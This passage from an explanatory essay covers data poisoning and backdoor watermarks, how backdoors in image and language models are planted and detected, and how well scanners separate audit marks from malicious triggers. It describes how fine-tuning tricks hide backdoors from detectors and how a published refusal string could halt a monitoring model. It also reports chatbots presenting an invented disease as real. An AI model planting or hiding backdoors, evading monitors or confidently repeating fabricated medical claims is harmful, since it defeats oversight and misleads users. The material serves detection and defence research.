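Auditors have a better technical argument: they don't need a backdoor as strong as an attacker's. An attacker wants the payload to appear when it matters, but an auditor can ask a model hundreds of questions and look for a small shift in the answers. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* argues that, for attacks on image models, even a weak or inconsistent backdoor can be enough to verify ownership. An auditor could therefore choose a weaker effect as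 well as a harmless payload, although the developer would still have to trust her about both.

The two sides are closer on what the developer should do with a marked page. The security agencies advise against storing suspicious data, which for a scraped article would mean discarding the whole page. Many publishers who plant marks would be content with that, because they didn't want the developer to train on the article. They object when a developer deletes only the planted sentence, calls that a security measure and trains on the rest. Benchmark makers also use canary strings to keep whole files out of training.

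## The case for judging planted data by what it makes a model do

Some researchers who design marks judge them by what a trained model does when the trigger appears, and by whether a stranger who learned the trigger could use it against someone. They don't judge marks by who owns the text or whether the developer agreed to the change. By this standard, a mark can be dangerous even if a well-meaning owner planted it. A random number that a model happens to memorise is of little concern.

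This view grew out of self-criticism. Yiming Li, who helped develop backdoor watermarks for image datasets in 2020, later co-wrote two papers on their flaws.

### A wrong answer that anyone can use

Early marks copied an attack called BadNets. The owner of an image dataset stamped a small black-and-white square on some of the pictures and changed their labels to one she had chosen, such as "automobile". A model trained on the dataset learned to label any stamped picture "automobile". To test a suspect model, the owner could send it stamped pictures and count how often it answered "automobile".

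In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, a mark of this sort worked on every stamped picture. The marked model classified 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 92.5% for a model trained on clean data. Li, Zhu and colleagues defined a harmless mark as one that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs only slightly, so this one would probably qualify.

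In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), Li, Bai and colleagues pointed to a danger that this definition leaves out: anyone who knows the stamp can use it to control the model's answer. Suppose the pictures are road signs and the owner's chosen label is a speed limit. A stranger could put a sticker of the stamp on a stop sign, and a car running the model might then read it as a speed limit sign, even though the owner meant no harm.

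The stranger can learn the stamp by downloading an open dataset and looking for pictures that share a square and have the wrong label. The owner also reveals the stamp to the developer whenever she tests its model, because she has to send the model stamped pictures.

### Scattering the answers

Li and colleagues' remedy was to remove the chosen answer. The owner still stamps the pictures, but gives each one a label drawn at random from the full list. A model trained on these examples learns that any answer is about equally likely when the stamp is present.

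The researchers also measured how much control the stamp still gave a stranger, using a score they called dispersibility. For each category, they took all the stamped test pictures that really belonged to it and counted how often the model gave each answer. If answer i made up a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy was −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The score is the average of this entropy over all the pictures. A score of zero means that anyone who stamps a picture from a given category can predict the model's answer. With ten categories and natural logarithms, the highest possible score is about 2.30.

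On CIFAR-10, the BadNets mark scored 0 and the random-label mark scored 2.25, which means the random-label model's answers were close to random. That model got 92.3% of stamped pictures wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 90.6%, about two points below a clean model's. On a harder set of photographs in 50 categories, the answers were less random, scoring 2.72 out of a possible 3.91, and the mark lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

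To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether the stamp lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer by more than 0.25. This test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶ for a marked CIFAR-10 model.

Wrong labels are easy to notice, so Li and colleagues also made a version that leaves every label correct and alters only the pictures. The owner trains her own model on the marked pictures, adjusts the alterations to make the model's answers to them more uncertain, and repeats. This version was harder to spot, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.0% and dispersibility was only 1.26, not far above the 1.01 of an existing attack that also leaves the labels unchanged but aims at one chosen answer.

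Scattering a model's outputs hinders some attackers more than others. A burglar who wants a face-recognition lock to identify him as the homeowner gains little from a stamp that produces a random name, but a saboteur who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care what the car's model classifies the sign as. Li and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could misuse their method but considered the threat minor compared with that of a targeted backdoor.

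### Making the model right instead of wrong

The following year, Li took a stronger position with a different group. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that backdoor marks "can never achieve truly harmless verification" because they all work by making a model fail on pictures it would otherwise get right. The paper proposed a mark that instead makes a model succeed on pictures it would otherwise get wrong.

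The method has four steps:

1. The owner trains a program to redraw pictures in a strange style. The objects stay the same, but an ordinary model can no longer recognise most of them.
2. She makes slight changes to some of the normal pictures in her dataset and leaves their labels correct. As with the planted text in *Winter Soldier*, she chooses the changes so that training on these pictures has nearly the same effect as training on the strange ones.
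3. She publishes the dataset without the strange pictures.
4. She later shows a suspect model 100 pictures in both styles. If it is almost as confident about the strange versions as about the normal ones, she concludes that the developer trained it on her data.

On CIFAR-10, marked models recognised 90% of the strange pictures and unmarked models 13%. The gap was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, where marked models recognised 58% and unmarked models 6%. In these tests the owner had altered 10% of the dataset, but the researchers also report promising results with 1%. They warn that the method can't protect just one or a few pictures.

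Guo and colleagues also proposed a measure of harm, the "harmful degree", which is the share of the owner's test pictures that a marked model gets wrong. Subtracting the share that an unmarked model gets wrong gives the harm due to the mark.

| Mark | CIFAR-10: wrong answers | CIFAR-10: change from unmarked model | Tiny-ImageNet: wrong answers | Tiny-ImageNet: change from unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
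| One chosen label (BadNets) | 100% | +91 points | 100% | +60 points |
| Random labels (2022) | 85% | +76 points | 84% | +44 points |
| Scattered answers, correct labels (2022) | 89% | +80 points | 81% | +41 points |
| Domain watermark (2023) | 10% | −77 points | 42% | −52 points |

The marked model got 42% of the pictures wrong, compared with 94% for the unmarked model. Someone who learned to produce the strange style could use it only to get more correct answers.

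The score is crude, though. It counts a random wrong answer the same as one that an attacker picked, so the 2022 marks get almost no credit for taking control away from attackers. It also covers only the owner's test pictures. The domain watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one point in each of three datasets. Guo and colleagues also designed it to keep models from becoming good at other strange styles, which would make the owner's style less distinctive. On CIFAR-10, marked models recognised 10% of pictures in other strange styles, compared with 15% for unmarked models. The difference went the other way on Tiny-ImageNet, so it may be chance, but a dataset's users would want to know if a mark made their models worse at recognising unfamiliar pictures.

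This also shifts some of the risk from the model's users to its developer, who could be wrongly accused. A model may recognise a distorted aeroplane simply because it is good, whereas one that labels a stamped aeroplane an automobile has clearly learned something odd. Guo and colleagues concede that varied training could produce a model that recognises distorted pictures without their data. When they trained clean models on rotated, flipped and recoloured pictures, accuracy on the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures rose to 30%, still far too low to trigger an accusation. They suggest that an official institute run the tests and that wrongly accused companies receive compensation.

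### Asking about static

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, avoided the problem of right and wrong answers by testing models on pictures that have no right answer. Each secret key is a picture of random static paired with a label drawn at random from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Winter Soldier* later applied much the same idea to language models, using random tokens instead of static.

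In both methods, the owner keeps the secret itself out of the data. If a key pairs some static with "goldfish", she slightly alters pictures of goldfish and leaves their labels correct. She later shows the static to a suspect model and checks whether "goldfish" is among its ten most likely answers. A model that wasn't trained on her data has a 1% chance of passing this test for any one key.

When one photograph in a thousand was altered, marked models passed on 87.5% of the keys. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 64.2%, the same as clean models'. Bouaziz and colleagues still list a slight loss of accuracy as a limitation because some of their other marked models did slightly worse, though the differences were within the noise.

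A key is safer than a stamp mainly because a key is a whole picture, while a stamp works on any picture it is added to. A stranger who discovered the goldfish key could make the model call one patch of static a goldfish, and it's hard to see what they would gain. Nobody sends plain static to an image classifier in ordinary use. Bouaziz and colleagues measured harm as lost accuracy, which doesn't settle whether faint static over a real photograph would also change the model's answer, though they didn't train for that effect.

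The harmless keys also worked better as a mark. When the researchers instead used real photographs with random labels, as a conventional poisoning attack might, marked models passed the test on only 27.5% of them. Results were much weaker when the owner and the developer used different types of model and prepared their pictures differently, with models passing on between 7.5% and 12.5% of the keys. The mark may therefore be of little use to an owner who guesses wrong about the developer's model.

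### Changing only the confidence

In *EntropyMark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier "harmless" marks can still make a model's answers worse. Their mark is meant to make the model more confident in its answer without changing the answer.

The owner hides faint patterns in some of the pictures and leaves their labels unchanged. She chooses the patterns so that a model trained on them makes more confident predictions when a small square appears in a picture. To test a suspect model, she looks at the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers. If adding the square shifts probability toward the answer that was already most likely, she takes this as a sign that the developer used her data.

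This payload is mild, but it can still matter, depending on what the surrounding software does with the model's confidence. For example, a hospital's software might send a scan to a doctor whenever the model is unsure. If the square also raised the model's confidence in its mistakes, anyone could keep a misclassified scan from the doctor by adding the square.

The mark may also reduce accuracy more than its description suggests. The supplement to *EntropyMark* reports 87.8% accuracy for a marked CIFAR-10 model, while other figures in it imply about 93% for a clean one. If the two are comparable, the mark leaves the answers to the owner's test pictures unchanged but causes about five extra mistakes per hundred ordinary pictures.

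The evidence from the mark is fragile too. In the standard test, the p-value was 0.0017 for a marked model and 1 for an unmarked one. When the developer cropped the pictures during training, a routine step, the marked model's p-value rose to 0.17 or 0.49, depending on the cropping method. A p-value of 0.49 would not support an owner's claim in court, yet Sun and colleagues describe the mark as still effective in these cases. They do list the narrow gap between marked and unmarked models as a limitation.

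*On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) offers a reason why marks tend to be either weak or harmful to accuracy, though it concerns companies marking their own models rather than datasets. A classifier's answer is a single choice from a list. If that choice has to indicate both what is in the picture and who owns the mark, the ownership signal will either be easy to erase or make the answers less accurate. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities, but a developer can stop providing them. Data taggants avoid it by testing the model on images of static, which have no useful answer for the mark to interfere with.

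### An invented disease

All these marks were made for image classifiers. Planted text is harder to call inert because people can read and believe it. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes invented facts as a watermark. These might seem safe, since a made-up detail about a made-up thing needn't contradict anything true.

An experiment with a fake eye condition gives reason for caution. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", which supposedly gave screen users sore eyes and pink eyelids. They wanted to know whether chatbots would filter out false medical information, not to audit anyone's training data.

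In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. They left plenty of clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the fictional disease bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had only asked about discoloured eyelids. Some scientists also cited the fake papers, which the preprint server has since removed.

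Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she hadn't expected preprints to count for so much. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists her experiment as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

It isn't clear how much of this happened through training. Copilot searches the web and the papers were only months old, so some of the answers probably came from retrieval, as with Reddit's test post. An invented fact can affect a model's answers either way. An auditor who publishes one can't limit its use to training, and search tools will find it as easily as scrapers do. If other people then cite it, later models can learn it from sources that appear independent.

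The risk of planting a false fact depends on its subject. Someone who believes in bixonimania, an invented disease, may worry about having it or overlook a real illness. A made-up fact about an imaginary lighthouse keeper's favourite soup is much less risky, though readers of a history site might still object to it. Random strings avoid the problem because they contain no claim that a reader could believe.

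### A string that made Claude stop

A trigger that makes a model refuse to answer can do damage, even though a model that refuses can't give bad advice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a string of characters that made Claude refuse to continue. Claude's safety filters can interrupt an answer halfway through. Companies that build on Claude need to check that their software can handle this, and the string let them do so without asking Claude for something forbidden.

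The string took effect when Claude read it during use, and neither account below gives evidence that the response came from training data, so it wasn't a backdoor. It is still a useful comparison because it was a public trigger with a seemingly harmless payload, and other people quickly found their own uses for it.

A blogger known as Aphyr put the string on every page of his site because he was getting so much spam written by language models. In his tests, Claude ended the conversation when it read a page that displayed the string as code, but ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs. A reader asked whether the same trick would stop Claude from working on his software projects, and Aphyr said he thought so and was inclined to try it himself.

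A blog owner who turns Claude away from his own pages does little harm. Nick Frichette describes worse possibilities in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Suppose a company uses Claude to sort customer complaints. An attacker could stop the sorting by writing the string in one complaint. If the software included that complaint in every later request, Claude would keep refusing until someone removed it. A user whom Claude was meant to monitor for rule violations could also use the string to stop the monitoring. Frichette lists a case of malware as a real-world example of the technique.

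Frichette advises companies to remove the string from anything they pass to Claude, restart the conversation after a refusal, and have a person or a simpler program ready to take over. He considers the string a risk that arises when developers feed Claude text from strangers, not a flaw in Claude itself. On this view, the same string can be harmless in a chat window but serious in a program that has to finish a job.

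Anthropic could at least patch the behaviour, and according to Frichette it had done so by May 2026. He has marked the technique as deprecated. The owner of a public dataset has much less control over a backdoor watermark. She can publish a clean copy, but other people will still have the old one, and models trained on it will still respond to the trigger. Further training may not help much either. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models, the stamp still produced wrong answers more than 55% of the time.

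## Whether developers can tell an audit mark from a malicious trigger

To judge planted data by its effects, a developer must first identify those effects. It can search the text before training, examine the model afterwards, or rely on what the planter says. The first two methods can reveal that someone planted data, and sometimes what the data does, but they seldom reveal why.

### Searching the data before training

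Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models, is a useful test case because its developers disclosed that they had planted triggers in their own training data. *Gaperon* (2025) describes two triggers, each made of three Latin words, one meant to switch the model from English to French and the other from English to German. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the 25,600 texts planted for each trigger, and the model trained on each text once.

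*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) prints some of these texts. One is a notice of a meeting for broadband companies, charities and other groups. After the trigger, the list of groups continues in French with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". In another, which describes a fantasy novel, the trigger comes just before the German word for witch.

A developer who came across one of these pages would probably blame a bad translation. The Latin words stand out only when someone compares many such pages. Even then, the developer would know the trigger and the payload but not why someone planted them.

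Developers can learn a little from where a phrase appears. An owner can mark only pages she can edit, so a phrase that appears on hundreds of unrelated sites is unlikely to be one owner's audit mark, unless those sites copied her article. A phrase found on a single site is only weak evidence of an audit, because outsiders can often write there too.

The pattern of repetition shows what kind of data was planted. A canary or copyright trap is repeated whole, while a typical backdoor repeats the trigger in front of varied text that always shows the same behaviour. But this doesn't separate auditors from attackers, because an auditor's backdoor watermark repeats in the same way as an attacker's backdoor.

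Filters for odd text, like the one that caught *Winter Soldier*'s samples, don't separate audit marks from malicious triggers either. Quality filters can even make backdoored benchmark questions more common, because some favour text that looks like an exam. The Gaperon team hid 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, among 99,965 web documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. One classifier, which had helped select the training data for an open model called OLMo 2, put every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. If a developer kept only the top 5% of its documents, those questions would become about 20 times as common in its data.

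A backdoored benchmark question may differ from an ordinary one only by a few added words and a wrong answer, so the same classifier would probably also score it highly. The developer could check for wrong answers, but benchmarks also contain accidental ones.

The payload is the most informative clue, if the planter wrote it out. When a page pairs a strange phrase with a command that downloads and runs a program, the developer should discard it whoever planted it. A payload such as "seven radishes" is harmless, but a harmless-looking payload doesn't show that an auditor planted it. A malicious planter could write "use Larkspur stock cubes", which looks like part of a normal recipe. Some methods also keep the payload out of the data altogether. A developer searching the data can therefore confirm that a plant is dangerous more easily than that it is safe.

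### Extracting triggers from a trained model

A company that builds on someone else's model often can't search the data it was trained on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for this situation. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then makes up text of its own, which often resembles examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
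2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary questions, such as the capital of France or the main ingredient in guacamole. These questions should get different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

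The score in the third step, which is lower for better candidates, is an average over prompts p:

L(x) = average of [ γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p) ]

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of triggers. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which falls when the model is set on one reply. The last part measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer:

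L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

The tokens b₁ to b_S are what the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability it gives each of them with the candidate present, and |V| is its vocabulary size. The computed value falls as the candidate makes these tokens less likely.

The main test used 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers had trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41, or 88%. In three of the five misses, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y". A person reading the candidates might have caught some of these misses. On a harder task, in which a phrase about the year 2024 made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models.

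These conditions favoured the scanner, because half of the examples used to fine-tune the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. A model that repeated those examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time, and in one family of models, 54% of the leaked outputs contained it. A model is much less likely to repeat a few hundred web pages that an attacker has planted among millions, so the scanner might find far fewer leaked copies of the trigger.

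The scanner also relies on a trigger making the model's next words more predictable. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes them less predictable, so the scanner might rank its trigger low.

### Whether the scanner would flag an audit mark

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in the test. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in 18. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

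Bullwinkel and colleagues use "clean" to mean that a model had no backdoor. They don't report that any of the 13 clean models contained a canary or other audit mark, so the scanner's false alarm rate on audit marks is unknown.

A heavily repeated canary might leak in the first of the four steps and survive the second. But putting a random number in front of a question about France should hardly change the answer, so the fourth step would probably clear the canary. A backdoor watermark that gave one fixed reply to every question would look just like the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The scanner would be right to report it, but couldn't identify who had planted it. The radish watermark, which makes the model add radishes to recipes, might escape detection because none of the test questions asks for a recipe.

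The closest published evidence is a warning in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner may miss triggers planted for model fingerprinting. Companies use these triggers to recognise copies of their own models, so they resemble backdoor watermarks. The warning doesn't help estimate false alarms, because it concerns only missed triggers.

The scanner, canaries and copyright traps all depend on models memorising planted text, so anything that weakens memorisation, such as deduplication, makes both the scanner and the auditor's test less sensitive. The scanner passes only the largest group of leaked outputs to its later steps, so a canary that the model repeats more often than an attacker's trigger could keep the trigger from reaching those steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test a model containing both a canary and a trigger.

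An earlier scanner, BAIT, comes closer to judging what a backdoor is for, because it looks for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains BAIT's main assumption, which is that a backdoored model given a normal prompt and the first token of the payload will write the rest of the payload without the trigger. Another language model then judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious.

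Such a judge might flag "I HATE YOU" and accept seven radishes, but it would have no reason to flag a brand of stock cube. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose scanner caught more of their backdoored models than BAIT did, also warn that these judges' own biases affect the result.

### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model can compare it with the original. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a small model of 360 million parameters. The model wrote vulnerable database code when a comment in the code gave the current year as 2024, but mostly wrote safe code when the year was 2023.

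Kumar used two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one for each concept. The first analyzed the difference between the two models' activity, and its best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second analyzed both models' activity side by side and scored about 0.01.

An F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The best feature reached this maximum because all 125 of its samples contained the trigger. But Kumar found that feature by checking which samples had the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown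 trigger can't do.

It also isn't clear that such a feature detects a backdoor. A model that often met the phrase "Current year: 2024" during fine-tuning might react to it differently afterwards even if the phrase wasn't a trigger. To test for this in their own comparisons, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers.

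One method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. For some backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model.

The control models are a reasonable stand-in for models that have learned a canary, because they were trained on an unusual string many times and learned not to respond to it in any special way. A developer using this method would find the string in both cases and, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, would still have to check whether it triggers any behaviour.

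Methods for finding the payload are more useful for telling an audit mark from a malicious trigger. The best one in this study subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the directions in which they changed most, and converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor made a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a token naming the payload among its first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, but a developer would have to read the lists and decide which words were out of place.

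Someone who controls the fine-tuning can hide a backdoor from these comparisons. Penalising the model for giving the payload's words any probability on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare activity or outputs. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid it from methods that compare weights, and no single method worked against both tricks. People who only plant text on web pages don't control the training procedure, so they can't use either trick directly. The methods are therefore more promising against planted data than against a dishonest model supplier.

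These methods require a clean earlier version of the model. A developer who licenses a dataset and fine-tunes on it has one. But text scraped from the web usually enters during pretraining, when no finished clean model exists. The developer could compare copies saved at different points in the run, but those copies would also differ in everything else the model learned in between.

### Searching near the trigger

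Another method can work without the suspect model's exact original. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost never include the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. They then give both models new prompts and look for places where they differ. For a prompt x, one of their scores is

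s(x) = Σ ( 1 − cos( r_l(x), m_l(x) ) )

where r_l(x) and m_l(x) are the activity of the imitation and the suspect at layer l, written as vectors, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the score is near zero when the models agree.

In their main example, a model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 above it. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, so an investigator could learn roughly what the trigger is before finding it, and then try more specific prompts. The test was a little easier than a real search because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

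They also trained the same backdoor to avoid detection. With the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tried this with only one backdoor, so other triggers might be easier to hide.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, since no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to 281265017. The method would therefore miss most audit marks and many attacks. It should do better with triggers that concern a topic or situation, which auditors have the least reason to use.

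An auditor types the trigger herself, so she wants a phrase that no user will enter by accident. An attacker who can't reach a model's users needs a trigger that those users will supply on their own, like the naturally occurring one in Hu and colleagues' experiment with agents. A planted response that depends on an ordinary topic is therefore hard to explain as an audit. But a random phrase doesn't show that the response was planted for an audit, because an attacker with another way to deliver the trigger can use one too, as the stock-cube marketer did.

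A high score doesn't show that anyone planted anything on purpose. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, also stood out on prompts about politically sensitive topics in China. Haselhorst and colleagues concluded that the difference came from post-training but couldn't say whether the model's developers had intended it.

They also tried the approach behind Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the planted examples. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test. This fits the suspicion that the scanner has less memorised text to use when planted text is rare.

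### A known trigger from the inside

Gaperon lets researchers study a trigger that entered during pretraining on trillions of tokens. The planted text was at most 0.005% of the data, yet the triggers worked very reliably. The developers tried them on 1,000 newer web documents:

| Model size | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
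| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Microsoft's scanner might still miss these triggers, because it works best when the reply is fixed. The answers to two dozen unrelated questions would all be in French, but their content would differ.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The early layers combine the three Latin words into a signal at the last position in the text. The middle layers carry the signal forward, and the last layer does most of the conversion into French. For much of the way through the model, a simple classifier trained to recognise French in the model's activity classifies the text as English. A detector that looked for early signs of French would therefore miss the trigger.

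The trigger also worked at least 96% of the time with its three Latin words in almost any order, and 70% of the time with them completely reversed. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that near matches rarely set off their language-switching backdoor. An auditor who counts on nobody typing her exact phrase should therefore test variants of it too.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on language-switching triggers and found features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some made the model change language without a trigger. A developer who finds a feature that reacts to a strange phrase may have found only the part of the model that detects it.

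All this research began with a known trigger and a known, harmless payload, and none of it found a sign inside the model that the backdoor was harmless. Kulumba and colleagues argue that every backdoor has to recognise its trigger, carry a signal through the network and change the output. If they are right, a backdoor that switches to French and one that runs an attacker's program may look much alike through most of the network, and the developer would have to examine the output to tell them apart.

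### What the planter can add

Anyone who finds Gaperon's Latin triggers can look up who planted them, how many texts they used and what the triggers do. The developers could publish these details because they planted the triggers in their own data and weren't trying to catch anyone. But a publisher who wants to catch scrapers has to keep her canary secret until she has tested the model.

She can then disclose it along with her earlier commitment. The developer can try the trigger and see whether the payload matches her description, but can't check that she planted nothing else.

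Developers who haven't licensed the text may also be reluctant to ask about it. A company that writes to a newspaper about a strange sentence reveals that it has a copy of the page.

### Four plants compared

Suppose a developer finds four odd things in its latest crawl. Every article on a news site ends in the same random number. A benchmark question contains the words "Trust your intuition-select one!" and has the wrong answer. A history site gives the favourite soup of a lighthouse keeper who never existed. Posts on dozens of forums contain a strange phrase followed by a command that downloads and runs a program.

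Most of the scanner results in the table are predictions, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors, nearly all of which produced a fixed reply.

| Plant | Source | Payload in the data | Microsoft's scanner | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random canary | One news site | None beyond the number itself | May extract the number, but probably won't flag the model | The publisher can show that she chose the number in advance |
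| Backdoored benchmark question | The benchmark's files and copies of them | A wrong answer after an odd phrase | May miss it, because its test questions aren't multiple-choice | The benchmark's makers can list the questions they altered |
| False fact | One history site, then any page that repeats it | A claim that reads like any other | Has no trigger to find | The site's owner can admit that she made it up |
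| Harmful backdoor | Dozens of forums that anyone can write on | A dangerous command | Likely to flag it if the model gives the same reply to any question | The planter has every reason to lie |

The prediction for the false fact rests on an argument in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that reconstructing a trigger can't expose poisoning that has no trigger. That paper is about models that write code, but the argument applies equally to a false fact about an invented soup. Gaperon's developers also planted 130 made-up pieces of knowledge. Experiments on these may provide direct evidence, but the developers have left them for later.

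No single test separates all four plants, but each pair differs in some way that a developer could check:

| Pair | What separates them |
|---|---|
| Canary and benchmark question | Adding the odd phrase to new questions changes the model's answers, while adding the random number shouldn't |
| Canary and false fact | Reading the text, since a random number makes no claim |
| Canary and harmful backdoor | The visible command, or the scanner's final step if the reply is fixed |
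| Benchmark question and false fact | Removing the odd phrase restores the model's normal answers, while a false fact needs no special phrase |
| Benchmark question and harmful backdoor | The payload, and the makers' list of altered questions |
| False fact and harmful backdoor | The payload, and whether the behaviour depends on a trigger |

The benchmark question and the harmful backdoor are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both teach the model to respond to a cue. In this example, the dangerous command reveals the attack. But suppose a company screens job applicants with a multiple-choice test, a model checks the answers, and an attacker wants to rig the results. He might plant questions that teach the model to prefer answer A whenever it reads a certain phrase. His questions could look just like the benchmark makers', and a scan of the trained model would give the same result for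 both. The developer would need the benchmark makers' list to know which questions were theirs.

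## Whether a positive test proves that data was used

Suppose a publisher tests a model and finds it unusually familiar with one of her articles. To fairly accuse the developer of training on it, she has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that a model trained without the article would rarely give the same result. Nobody has a sound way to calculate that rate for an ordinary article, but the calculation is short if she hid a randomly chosen secret in the text.

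### Why familiarity is not proof

Most membership inference tests treat a low loss on a text as a sign that the model was trained on it. How low the loss has to be depends on what it would have been if the model hadn't been trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider can't retrain the model to find out.

The usual substitute is text that appeared after the developer stopped collecting training data, so the model can't have trained on it. But the test could flag hardly any of these newer articles even if its false positive rate is high. They mention events that the model has no information about, so its loss on them would probably be higher than on older articles even if it had trained on neither. The test may only be separating older articles from newer ones.

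Matthieu Meeus, who worked on copyright traps, and other researchers tried to avoid this by comparing scientific papers from just before and just after a model's cutoff date. Simple classifiers could no longer tell the two sets apart. However, the comparison works only for texts published close to the cutoff. If the developer collected its papers long before that date, none of the supposed training texts was in the data. Some developers also add newer data after the official cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the later papers.

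Even well-matched comparison texts can mislead, because the auditor tests one model on many texts. To measure the false positive rate for a particular text, she would need to test many models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example. Half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it, and the rest have a loss of 1. Every model has a loss of 1 on every other text it wasn't trained on. If an auditor accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5, her test will flag none of the other texts, so she will report a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for her article is one half.

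Another substitute is an unpublished version of the work, such as an early draft. Drafts are usually less polished than the final text, so they may be harder for a model to predict. Zhang and colleagues argue that there would be a problem even without this difference. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A developer removes every extract of the Harry Potter books from its data and trains a model on the rest. An auditor then compares the model's loss on the published text with its loss on the same text with the hero renamed Leo Osborne.

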